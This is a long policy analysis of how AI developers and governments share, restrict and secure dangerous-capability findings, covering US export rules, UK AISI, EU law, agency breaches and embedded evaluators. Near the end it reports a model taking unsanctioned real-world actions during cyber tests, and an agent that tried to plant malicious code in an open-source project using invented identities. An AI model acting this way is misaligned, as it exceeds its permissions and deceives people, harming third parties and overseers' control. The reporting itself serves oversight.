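BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, takes a more conventional approach. It requires a license for advanced chips going to data centers that sell large amounts of remote computing to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The license applies to the shipment of the chips, so BIS doesn't need to treat every login as an export. The rule doesn't settle whether BIS can control access to a model.

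Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds for worrying models in a temporary category of the control list instead of sending private letters. This would be fairer because every developer could see the limit in advance. Congress or a court would still need to settle BIS's authority over remote use.

### Nationality is a poor substitute for need to know

Export law and need-to-know rules can conflict over whether the same person may have access. Under the Commerce rules, a developer may show controlled technology to any US citizen on its staff, including someone in marketing with no reason to see it, but may need a license to show it to the French engineer who built the safeguard. A French citizen who is a US permanent resident could see it without a license, but normally couldn't get a security clearance.

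Considering nationality makes some sense, because a foreign government can put pressure on its citizens, especially those with family at home, and a passport is easier to check than a person's loyalties. But citizens also steal secrets, and every unnecessary reader makes a finding easier to leak. The June order showed the opposite danger of restricting access too broadly. For two weeks, it barred all of Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, regardless of their roles.

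A developer has to apply both rules. It should first choose the few people who need a finding, then check whether any of them needs a license. If it starts by selecting people by nationality, it will probably share the finding too widely and still leave out the right expert. It also should not limit access to US citizens just to be safe. Permanent residents and refugees can receive technology under the Commerce rules on the same terms as citizens, and an employer that excludes them without a legal reason may violate federal discrimination law.

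Licenses take time, so before testing begins, a developer should apply for licenses covering any foreign specialists it expects to need. The application can describe the type of technology without revealing any results. Any future emergency order from BIS should, from the day it is issued, exempt employees who are repairing a safeguard. Anthropic's foreign staff waited two weeks for an exemption that covered only one of the models.

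### Whether the order discourages reporting

The Amazon report reached people with the power to act, as a warning should, but they responded by shutting down the developer's product. Another developer that finds a weakness in its own model could reasonably wonder whether telling the government would have the same result.

No public evidence shows that a developer has withheld a finding for this reason. Anthropic responded to the order by promising to share more, and later in the year both Anthropic and OpenAI told officials about their progress against encryption. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any developer that skips the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409, and that the industry now knew this.

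That threat probably encourages companies to submit models for testing, but it is less likely to make them candid. A company can give officials access to a model while doing less to draw out its most dangerous abilities, or avoid writing down an awkward result. Outsiders would find these choices very hard to detect, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the order did no harm.

The order may also affect reports about other companies' models. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models and owns part of the company, so it had little commercial reason to want Fable 5 switched off, but a direct competitor might have a strong reason to want a rival's model switched off. Outside researchers could become more reluctant to report minor jailbreaks if they think officials will overreact, and developers could become more reluctant to let outsiders look for them.

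A common scale for judging severity would help, and Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone else could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would have scored very low on the first measure. Developers have an interest in low scores, so CAISI should do the scoring when the government is considering an order.

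Before restricting a model, the government should also give the developer a written account of the finding and check whether other available models can do the same thing. Anthropic's comparison involved only a handful of models, so CAISI could probably run a similar one within days. A developer that reported the problem itself should normally get a short, fixed period to fix it before officials impose any restriction. The main objection is that attackers might find the same weakness in the meantime. Officials should therefore be able to act at once if an attack is under way or the weakness could soon cause serious harm, but they should have to put their reasons in writing and have another agency review them within a week.

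## Sharing findings with allied governments

A developer with an export license still has to decide whether a second government should have a finding. Suppose the developer in the invented examples has reported its biology finding to CAISI, and UK AISI asks for the same results. The developer could send its report to UK AISI, ask CAISI to pass the report on, or let UK AISI test the model and reach its own conclusions.

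If the developer sends the report to UK AISI, it can negotiate the terms, but CAISI may never learn that a second copy exists. If CAISI sends it, US officials can attach conditions, though they may also delay for their own reasons. If UK AISI tests the model itself, it creates a new finding under British law and can tell Canada about it, unless its agreement with the developer forbids that.

CAISI faces a similar decision when British officials ask it directly for findings. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime, so CAISI would be wise to get the developer's consent. The developer can save time by listing in the original report which allied agencies may see which parts.

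### How UK AISI receives and protects findings

Developers choose whether to show UK AISI their models. The British government has published broad, non-binding memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not the detailed terms of testing. Some of the access has been extensive. Anthropic said in 2025 that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The company used their findings to change its defenses.

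UK AISI moved in July 2026, when the government scrapped its technology ministry and sent AI policy to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026)). It works closely with the NCSC and defense science agencies, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. These ties give it access to secret knowledge about real attackers, but a developer should ask whether a distribution list that names UK AISI also covers those agencies. The answer matters because GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, runs Britain's process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for spying.

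In 2024 UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, said it kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It planned to publish only some results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. Developers publish some of the rest. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic's public report on those models included results from UK AISI.

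Because UK AISI is part of a government department, anyone can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. How far a record is protected from disclosure depends on where the information came from.

| Information | Main exemption | Can the public interest override it? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's confidential report | Information received in confidence | Not under the act, though the law of confidence has its own public interest defense |
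| UK AISI's own test results | National security or commercial interests | Yes |
| Information from the NCSC | Information from security bodies | No |
| Information a US agency gave in confidence | International relations | Yes |

UK AISI's own results therefore have weaker protection than the developer's report, even when both describe the same capability. Officials would almost certainly still withhold a pathogen protocol, but they might find it harder to justify withholding the failure rate in the autonomy finding.

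The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes some leaks a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. It covers damaging disclosures about defense, international relations and some other subjects, as well as disclosures of information likely to lead to a crime, which would probably include a working exploit. Officials and contractors also commit an offense if they fail to take reasonable care of a document the act protects.

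### How governments pass on secrets

Governments exchange classified information under general security agreements. The one between the United States and Britain dates from 1961, and the EU has agreements with both countries. Each side promises to protect the other's secrets about as well as its own, show them only to cleared people with a need to know, and report any loss. The agreements also match up each side's markings, but some levels have no equivalent. Britain abolished its Confidential level in 2014, so it normally handles an ally's Confidential papers as Secret, and fewer people at UK AISI may be able to read them.

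The recipient also needs permission from the government that supplied the information before sharing it with anyone else. Under this rule of originator consent, Britain could not give a classified American finding to Australia without asking Washington, even though all three are close allies. The rule may explain why the NCSC, which learned of the December cryptography findings from its American partner, confirmed them without naming the algorithms.

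Originator consent makes governments more willing to share findings, since they keep some control over where the information goes. But it can slow down a response. If British DNA synthesis companies needed the details of an American biology finding, UK AISI would have to wait for permission to tell them. The supplying government should give that permission in advance for a short version that defenders can use.

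Courts can order disclosure despite the rule. In 2010 the Court of Appeal in London ordered the publication of seven paragraphs summarizing what American intelligence had told Britain about the treatment of the detainee Binyam Mohamed. The United States had warned that publication could damage intelligence sharing. The judges relied heavily on an American court having already made similar findings public. Parliament restricted such disclosures in 2013.

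General security agreements usually cover only classified information. A developer's own report is normally unclassified, so if CAISI sends it to UK AISI, its protection depends on what the two institutes and the developer have agreed. Sharing information with another government can also make it easier to classify. If UK AISI gives CAISI a test result in confidence, US rules treat it as foreign government information, which officials may classify and whose unauthorized disclosure is presumed to damage national security. The developer would keep its copy of the result, but it might not be allowed to read what the two governments had written to each other.

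### What the AI institutes share in practice

The US and British institutes have worked together most closely. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes their memorandum of understanding and the start of joint testing. In late 2024 they tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, then published reports on both.

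The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024 and since renamed, began with ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the EU. In joint exercises, members have mostly compared testing methods, for example by running the same tests in different languages. This helps governments agree on what a score means and involves few secrets. There is no public evidence that members routinely exchange unpublished dangerous-capability findings through the network. It would be a poor channel for them, because a security breach at any one member could expose a finding sent to all.

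Britain has also made separate arrangements. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to collaborate on evaluation practices and share research findings. A joint statement with Germany followed in June. "Research findings" could include anything from a draft paper to a jailbreak, so a developer should not assume that its results are excluded.

### The White House's request to test first

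Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported on September 24, 2026 that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico relied on a senior administration official and one other person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

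The administration official said the aim was to ensure US systems were secure before partners received the models. According to Stan, the official also noted that the developers are American and said the White House treats every new frontier model this way. The request followed months of growing federal control. In July, Constantin (2026) had reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use the two developers' new models.

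By then Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, from UK AISI. It had released the model only to a set of US organizations and said it was working with the government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office told the Financial Times that UK AISI was still collaborating closely with Anthropic. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on September 22. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

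The request may not fully explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. In August, UK AISI disclosed that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the open internet during its cyber tests, so Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations. Ticong also points out that UK AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic restricted the model's use to selected US organizations. If American testing always came first, as the official said, then probably only the length of Britain's wait changed in September.

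The White House relented within weeks. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that developers could again give Britain early access. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the Telegraph's account that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change and that it also covered Google DeepMind. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a guide to Anthropic's November report on its next models, has a section on UK AISI testing. This suggests that the institute is involved again, but not necessarily that it tested the new models before their release.

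A short American head start is defensible for cyber capabilities. If a model can find flaws in US government networks, officials reasonably want to fix them before more people use the model. That reasoning doesn't apply to a biology test. Even for cyber, a head start that lasts until release leaves UK AISI no time to produce findings that could still change the safeguards. The White House should limit the head start to perhaps two weeks, and let both institutes test at the same time when the danger isn't to American systems.

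### What Article 78(5) allows

Article 78(5) of the AI Act, which RGPD reproduces, governs how the European AI Office shares confidential information with governments outside the EU. The Commission and member states may exchange such information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" where necessary, but only if they already have a confidentiality arrangement with the country that guarantees adequate protection, and the exchange complies with international and trade agreements.

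No arrangement for sharing AI findings with allied governments appears to be public. The EU's security agreements with the United States and Britain could cover a classified annex, but not an ordinary Model Report. The AI Office also has an administrative arrangement with Singapore on AI safety, but an agreement to cooperate does not necessarily guarantee confidentiality.

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI is a regulator, so a strict reading of "regulatory authorities" would exclude the two foreign offices best able to understand a finding. Any future arrangement should therefore name the institutes it covers.

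In the meantime, a developer can permit the AI Office to share its Model Report with allied governments. Companies under investigation in several countries often sign similar waivers, which let competition authorities discuss their confidential documents with each other. The AI Office can also issue a warning that contains nothing confidential. The gap matters most when the AI Office discovers something in its own tests, or when a European developer has told nobody else.

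### When US secrecy conflicts with an EU Model Report

US law may forbid an American developer to disclose a result that the EU expects to see. The EU code has an exception for national security laws, but whether it covers the omission depends on what is preventing the disclosure.

| Obstacle | Does the code's exception apply? | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| US officials have classified the result | Probably | Redact it and report its own unclassified tests in full |
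| The result needs an export license | Perhaps, until the license arrives | Apply months before release |
| An official has asked the company to keep quiet | Probably not | Ask for a binding order, or delay the EU release |

Classification causes the hardest conflict. Suppose the NSA uses classified questions to test the model from the cyber finding and discovers that the model can take over entire water networks. One cleared manager at the company reads the result. Colleagues without clearances are writing a Model Report that calls the risk acceptable, based on their own simulation of a single plant, and the manager can't tell them why they are wrong.

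The exception lets the company leave out the NSA's result, but it doesn't make the company's conclusion true. The manager should not approve the release until the safeguards are strong enough for the danger the NSA found, even if the manager can't explain why. The company should also ask the NSA for an unclassified summary, or ask the US government to send the result to the Commission under their security agreement. If neither works, the company could invite the AI Office to run its own test. The Commission would own the result of that test, and American secrecy rules would apply to it only if the testers had relied on classified material.

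The code's exception may also not protect a company that receives a formal request for information from the Commission. The AI Act lets the Commission fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers to such a request, and it contains no express exception for foreign secrecy laws. If the two laws conflicted, the company would probably obey American law, because its employees could go to prison for disclosing classified information, while the EU can only fine the company or keep its model off the market. The Commission would do better to agree on a procedure with the US government before such a conflict arises than to rely on fines.

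The September request reportedly concerned only Britain, where testing is voluntary, so it did not cause this conflict. If the White House made the same request about the AI Office, a developer could comply with both governments only by postponing its European release.

### How many governments should know

Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, but the increase depends on how well everyone else protects the finding. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 10 percent chance of leaking a finding in a given year, each agency has a 2 percent chance, and these risks are independent. With one agency, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.90 × 0.98, or about 12 percent. With two agencies it is about 14 percent, and with ten it is about 26 percent.

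Refusing to tell one careful ally therefore achieves little if the developer is the weakest holder, and it may well be. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Someone who can steal a model can probably steal a report about it too. But the same numbers are also a reason not to send a finding to ten governments by default, and a single careless agency could be riskier than several careful ones.

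Giving an ally the model itself adds a separate risk, because the model may take unsanctioned actions during testing. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's investigation also covered other models. One agent in that wider group tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm. UK AISI no longer turns on internet access by default. A written report doesn't carry this risk, so an ally that only needs a warning should receive the report and not the model.

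Still, an ally that runs its own tests can catch mistakes that a reader of the report would miss. In the same incident, a second government's tests exposed behavior that mattered to everyone using the model. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run evaluations touching on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Different governments hold different parts of that knowledge, so a second government's test can find something the first could not.

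The case for telling allies is strongest for biology, because outbreaks cross borders and each country has its own hospitals and DNA synthesis companies. Allied health agencies need to know which kinds of laboratory work the model helped with, but they don't need the transcripts. For the cyber finding, Britain needs the controller's name only if British plants use it, and it can protect those plants without seeing the exploit. For the autonomy finding, a second opinion is more useful than additional defenders, so it makes sense to show the six transcripts to a few specialists at UK AISI, and to no other foreign agency until those specialists reach a conclusion.

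## Protecting the findings inside the receiving agency

Once a finding reaches an agency, its security depends on routine matters such as who has the password and who is copied on emails. Government agencies have often got these wrong, including those whose main job is security.

### Six government failures

| Failure | Material exposed | How long | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency, late 2020 | Confidential files on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine | More than a month, according to the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant | Intruders got into one of the agency's applications |
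| British Ministry of Defence, February 2022 | Details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain | 18 months before the ministry noticed | An official emailed a spreadsheet without realizing how many rows it held |
| Massachusetts Air National Guard, 2022–23 | Classified intelligence, much of it about the war in Ukraine | More than a year | Jack Teixeira, an IT worker with a Top Secret clearance, posted it in online chat groups |
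| CISA's chemical-facility database, January 2024 | Possibly chemical plants' security plans and staff details | Three days | Intruders used a flaw in remote-access products made by Ivanti |
| CISA's acting director, summer 2025 | Contracting documents marked "For Official Use Only" | Unknown | He uploaded them to the public version of ChatGPT |
| CISA contractor, November 2025 to May 2026 | Passwords and access keys for dozens of internal systems | Six months | The contractor kept them in a public code repository |

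The chemical database is the closest American parallel to a store of dangerous-capability findings, because companies used it to describe their own weak points to the government. In a June 2024 letter to the companies, CISA (2024) listed what the intruders might have reached, including vulnerability assessments and site security plans, but said it had found no evidence that they copied anything. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* reports that the agency took two systems offline. CISA had ordered other agencies to protect their Ivanti equipment only four days before the intrusion began. Congress had let the chemical program's legal authority expire in July 2023, so by the time of the intrusion CISA had been storing the data for six months without being able to use it.

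The European Medicines Agency is a better parallel for the AI Office because companies send it confidential scientific data to get products approved. Hackers who stole vaccine files from the agency posted some of them online in January 2021. The agency said the hackers had first altered some of the stolen emails in a way that could damage trust in vaccines.

The contractor's repository could have done more damage than the theft of any single report, because a working password can open every file on a system. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, broke the story on May 18. The contractor worked for Nightwing and had administrative access to the platform where CISA develops its software. According to The Stack, the repository was named "Private-CISA" and held 844 megabytes of material, and the researcher who found it on May 14 at first suspected a hoax. GitHub, which hosted the repository,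 normally blocks people from publishing passwords by accident, but the contractor had switched that protection off.

The ChatGPT uploads involved much less sensitive material, but they show how a senior official can be exempted from a security rule. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* relays a Politico report that the uploads set off automatic security alerts and led to a review by the Department of Homeland Security. The alerts came only after the documents had left the agency. CISA blocks ChatGPT by default, but its spokeswoman said in IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* that Gottumukkala, the acting director, had used it under an authorized temporary exception. An agency that holds dangerous findings should not grant its leaders such exceptions.

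These cases can't show how often agencies fail to protect secrets, because agencies that succeed rarely make the news. CISA accounts for half of the table partly because journalists watch it closely. It had also lost nearly a third of its workforce since January 2025, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Britain has some of the same weaknesses, though that doesn't mean a breach has occurred. *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, November 2026) reports that a researcher found more than 100 serious flaws in software written by the British government.

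The record adds support to the Congressional Research Service's warning that Executive Order 14409 could make federal systems a more attractive target. The service also noted that the order relies on existing budgets, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the new AI clearinghouse for the 2027 fiscal year. Without dedicated funding, the clearinghouse will probably have only the security its host agency already has.

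### The controls, strongest first

The strongest control is not to collect the item, because none of the failures above could have exposed a file the agency never received. Officials who request an item from a developer should therefore have to name the decision it will inform, and so should developers who offer one. The drawback is that the agency may need the item urgently later, when the developer is slow to respond or no longer trusts the agency.

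The next option is for officials to view the item at the developer's site. This creates no new copy, but it adds a reader, who usually takes notes. Officials tend to write down the parts that surprised them, so the agency has to protect the notes as carefully as it would the original. It can also ask visitors to write up only their conclusions before they go and leave any other notes with the developer.

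If people from several agencies need to read the same transcripts over several weeks, traveling to the developer each time becomes impractical. The receiving agency can then set up a supervised data room, where readers leave their phones outside and use computers that can't print or send anything. Online data rooms, like those companies use to show contracts to possible buyers, are much less secure because nobody can stop a reader at home from photographing the screen.

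If analysts need a copy they can search and run tools on, that copy belongs on a machine with no network connection. An intruder coming in over the internet, as happened with the chemical database, could not have reached such a machine. Malicious software can still get in through devices that people plug in. In 2008, an infected flash drive at a military base in the Middle East put malicious software onto the US military's classified networks, which have no direct connection to the internet.

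Reader lists, logs and marked copies are for files that have to be on a shared system. The list limits who can open a file, and the log records who did. A marked copy differs slightly from everyone else's, perhaps in spacing or wording, so that a leaked page can be traced to the person who received it. Logs can help identify a suspect quickly. In 2017, after a news outlet asked the government about a secret NSA report, investigators found that six people had printed it and that one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the outlet from her work computer. The FBI arrested her two days before the article appeared, but the outlet still published the report. These controls therefore rank below the ones that limit copies, and they mainly deter people who would mind being caught.

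Vetting staff protects findings less than people often assume. It can exclude people with large debts or undisclosed foreign contacts, but it does little to identify who will email the wrong spreadsheet by mistake. It also fails to catch some deliberate leakers, such as Jack Teixeira, who passed vetting and later posted classified US documents on Discord. Vetting also creates records that spies want. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people.

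A deletion date comes last because it gives no protection until it arrives, but it is the cheapest control and would have removed the chemical plants' files before the intruders came. US agencies can't just promise to delete a report after a year, because federal law lets them destroy records only under schedules that the National Archives has approved. An agency that expects findings should get a schedule with a short retention period approved in advance. Deletion must also cover backups and email attachments, and the surest way to do that is to encrypt every copy from the start and then destroy the key.

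An agency can use weaker controls for less sensitive items. The failure rate from the hypothetical autonomy finding can be stored on an ordinary office network with a short reader list. The six transcripts should be kept on an isolated machine if the agency must hold them.

### What the US standards require

A finding held by a US agency will usually count as controlled unclassified information unless officials classify it. This is unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. The National Archives' list of eligible categories includes proprietary business information and information about weaknesses in computer systems, so most findings would probably qualify.

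Federal systems that hold this material must meet at least the government's "moderate" security level, which is for information whose loss would cause serious harm. Contractors and other outsiders follow a separate NIST standard, SP 800-171, which covers matters such as access, logging, training and incident response. The government also has a "high" level for losses that would be severe or catastrophic, and the leak of a pathogen protocol would fit that description. The rules allow an agency to use the high level internally or to agree on it with an outside party. A developer should ask for it in writing, at least for the annex.

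By default, an agency may share controlled unclassified information with anyone who has a "lawful government purpose", a looser standard than need to know that could cover a great many officials. But the agency can add markings that narrow the audience. One of them, DL ONLY, limits a document to the people or organizations on an attached list. Another, DISPLAY ONLY, lets officials show a document to a foreign recipient without handing over a copy. Agencies can therefore use reader lists and supervised viewing without any new rule. The developer can only request these markings, and the agency has to apply them.

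Classified networks give much better protection against outsiders. The main one for Secret material, SIPRNet, is separate from the internet, and readers use it from approved rooms. An agency can keep an unclassified report on such a network without classifying the report, and the developer's own copy stays free of secrecy rules. This works well for a file that few people need. However, every reader must have a clearance, so a biologist at CAISI without one could not open the file, and moving it back to an ordinary computer requires a review.

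A separate network does not stop an insider. Jack Teixeira took the material he leaked from classified systems. The Air Force's inspector general later found that supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job, told him to stop, and failed to report everything they knew to security officials. A clearance often lets a person browse far more on such networks than their duties require, so an agency that stores a finding there still has to restrict access to the individual file.

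Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity but doesn't specify a standard, so the AI Office could adopt some of these measures. The "high" baseline and the attached reader list would be the most useful.

### How much the number of readers matters

Suppose each reader has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a leak each year, independent of the other readers. Both assumptions are invented. The chance of at least one leak among *n* readers in a year is then 1 − 0.995<sup>*n*</sup>. The table also shows the results if training or better tools halve each reader's risk.

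| Readers | Yearly chance of a leak at 0.5% each | Yearly chance of a leak at 0.25% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% | 22% |
| 200 | 63% | 39% |

Halving the number of readers has almost the same effect as halving the risk that each one leaks the file. Removing names from a list is usually much easier than making everyone on it twice as careful, so an agency should start there. With 20 readers, either step cuts the total risk of a leak nearly in half. With 200, either step cuts it only from 63 percent to 39 percent, because even if some readers are removed, one of the others would often leak the file anyway. An agency whose list has grown to 200 therefore needs to cut it to 20.

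Risk grows with the length of access as well as the number of readers. Twenty people who keep access for five years pose the same risk as 100 people who have it for one year, about 39 percent. Deleting the findings after one year lowers the risk from those twenty people to 9.5 percent.

Some readers are less careful than others. If one of the 20 has a 10 percent chance of leaking and the other 19 have the usual 0.5 percent, the chance of at least one leak rises from 9.5 to about 18 percent. That one person adds roughly as much risk as the other 19 combined, which is a good reason to withdraw access from someone who keeps breaking small rules.

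The independence assumption fails most clearly when readers share a computer system, because one break-in exposes the file no matter how few people can open it. If the server has a 5 percent chance of a break-in each year, the total yearly risk of exposure is about 14 percent with 20 readers and about 10 percent with 10. Cutting the list further can't bring the total below 5 percent, so an agency with weak servers gains more from moving the file off them than from removing readers.

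### Embedded assessors

In late 2026, two developers began letting outside assessors work inside their offices. The assessors are not government agencies, but officials could use similar access terms to inspect a finding without taking it away.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had received employee-like access. The company wants to account publicly for its decisions, but some of the evidence behind them could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so METR sees the evidence and publishes its reasoned conclusions. The team has six people, who use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

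OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers, Transluce examines model behavior, and Goodfire specializes in interpreting models' internal workings.

| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions |
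| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR at OpenAI | Planned access to records and checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Publishes after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
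| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings, mainly to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publishes some of what it learns |

Several of these agreements let assessors describe what they could not see or publish, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". If OpenAI redacts evidence, Apollo can explain how that affects its conclusions. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to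 confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to list which access requests OpenAI approved and which it rejected.

The terms of METR's reviews at Anthropic have improved quickly. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the internal version of the company's August Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. For the review METR published two weeks later, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing passages mattered.

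That second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), suggests that confidential access can produce real disagreement. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other non-public data. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can learn this without seeing the data, though they have to trust METR's judgment.

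Critics think OpenAI has promised more than it has delivered. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that independent evaluators would get employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

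Some of these limits make sense for security. Transluce's staff work on site using devices that OpenAI provides, so a thief who breaks into Transluce's own network should find little. Small evaluators do face this risk. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and, in May, tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterward.

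The rule about talking to employees is harder to defend on security grounds. An employee who describes a problem to an assessor inside the building hasn't moved any file, and the assessor is already bound to keep secrets. The rule mostly protects the company from having the problem published in a report. OpenAI also screens the assessors' staff, which is easier to justify on security grounds but lets the company reject people who ask awkward questions.

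Government inspectors could work in much the same way. CAISI might place two or three people at each large developer, where they could read transcripts and watch tests without bringing copies back to Washington. They would need different reporting terms. A nonprofit may be able to tolerate a ban on publishing results about internal-only models, but a government wants to hear about a dangerous model before its release. Transluce partly solves this by giving its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Inspectors could likewise give a few named officials the full account in person and send everyone else a short summary. The developer should be able to ask for careful handling of a passage but not to remove it.

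Inspection without copying also prevents outsiders from repeating a test, because its questions and transcripts never leave the building. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. An agency that relies on embedded staff should therefore keep a few test sets of its own and run them on several companies' models.

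Finally, someone who works beside a company's staff for months may start to share their views. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and a government program could also move its inspectors between companies every year or so. Developers would probably dislike that, because each rotation adds people who have seen their secrets.

### Whom to tell about a breach

An agency that suspects a leak should call the developer the same day. The developer can block a leaked jailbreak, tighten its filters or pause access to a model within hours, and it knows better than the agency what the stolen pages would let someone do. CISA wrote to the chemical facilities nearly five months after the intrusion, long enough for any thief to have used the plans.

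US law does not guarantee that an agency will tell a developer when its findings leak. Agencies must report a security incident to CISA within an hour of identifying it, and must tell Congress about a major one within seven days. EU institutions have 24 hours to warn their shared cybersecurity service of a significant incident. But these rules mainly help governments repair their own systems. A developer that wants to hear about a leak should write a deadline into its agreement with the agency. The deadline should run from the first reasonable suspicion of a leak, because investigations can take months to confirm one.

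The agency should next tell whoever can reduce the harm. If the name of the water-treatment controller leaks, it should tell the manufacturer and the plants that use the controller, because the plants may have to install temporary protections at once instead of waiting for a scheduled shutdown. It should also tell the other holders of the finding, since the same attacker may be inside their networks. These warnings should go by phone or over a separate system, because an intruder still reading the agency's email would otherwise learn that the agency had noticed the breach.

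### What to assume lost

The safest assumption is that the intruder has everything the compromised account or machine could reach, even if the logs show less. Intruders can delete logs, and many systems never record when someone reads a file without downloading it. After the chemical database breach, CISA found no evidence of theft but still notified every participant whose information the intruders might have seen. If the data was strongly encrypted and the intruder could not reach the keys, the agency can assume that less was exposed.

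The first step after a leak is to replace any exposed passwords and keys, because someone could use them to steal more. After researchers and KrebsOnSecurity alerted CISA to the contractor's repository, some of the exposed keys for its cloud computing accounts remained valid for another 48 hours. On May 22, eight days after a researcher found the repository, KrebsOnSecurity reported that the agency was still struggling to cancel the leaked credentials. An agency can avoid such delays by keeping a current list of which keys open which systems and practicing how to replace them all.

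Nobody can replace the contents of a finding in the same way. Once a laboratory method has leaked, the agency has to plan as though it will stay in circulation permanently, and bring forward the defenses it had planned to build over several years. It should also stop withholding the method from the defenders who need it most, such as vaccine researchers, because doing so no longer keeps it from whoever stole it.

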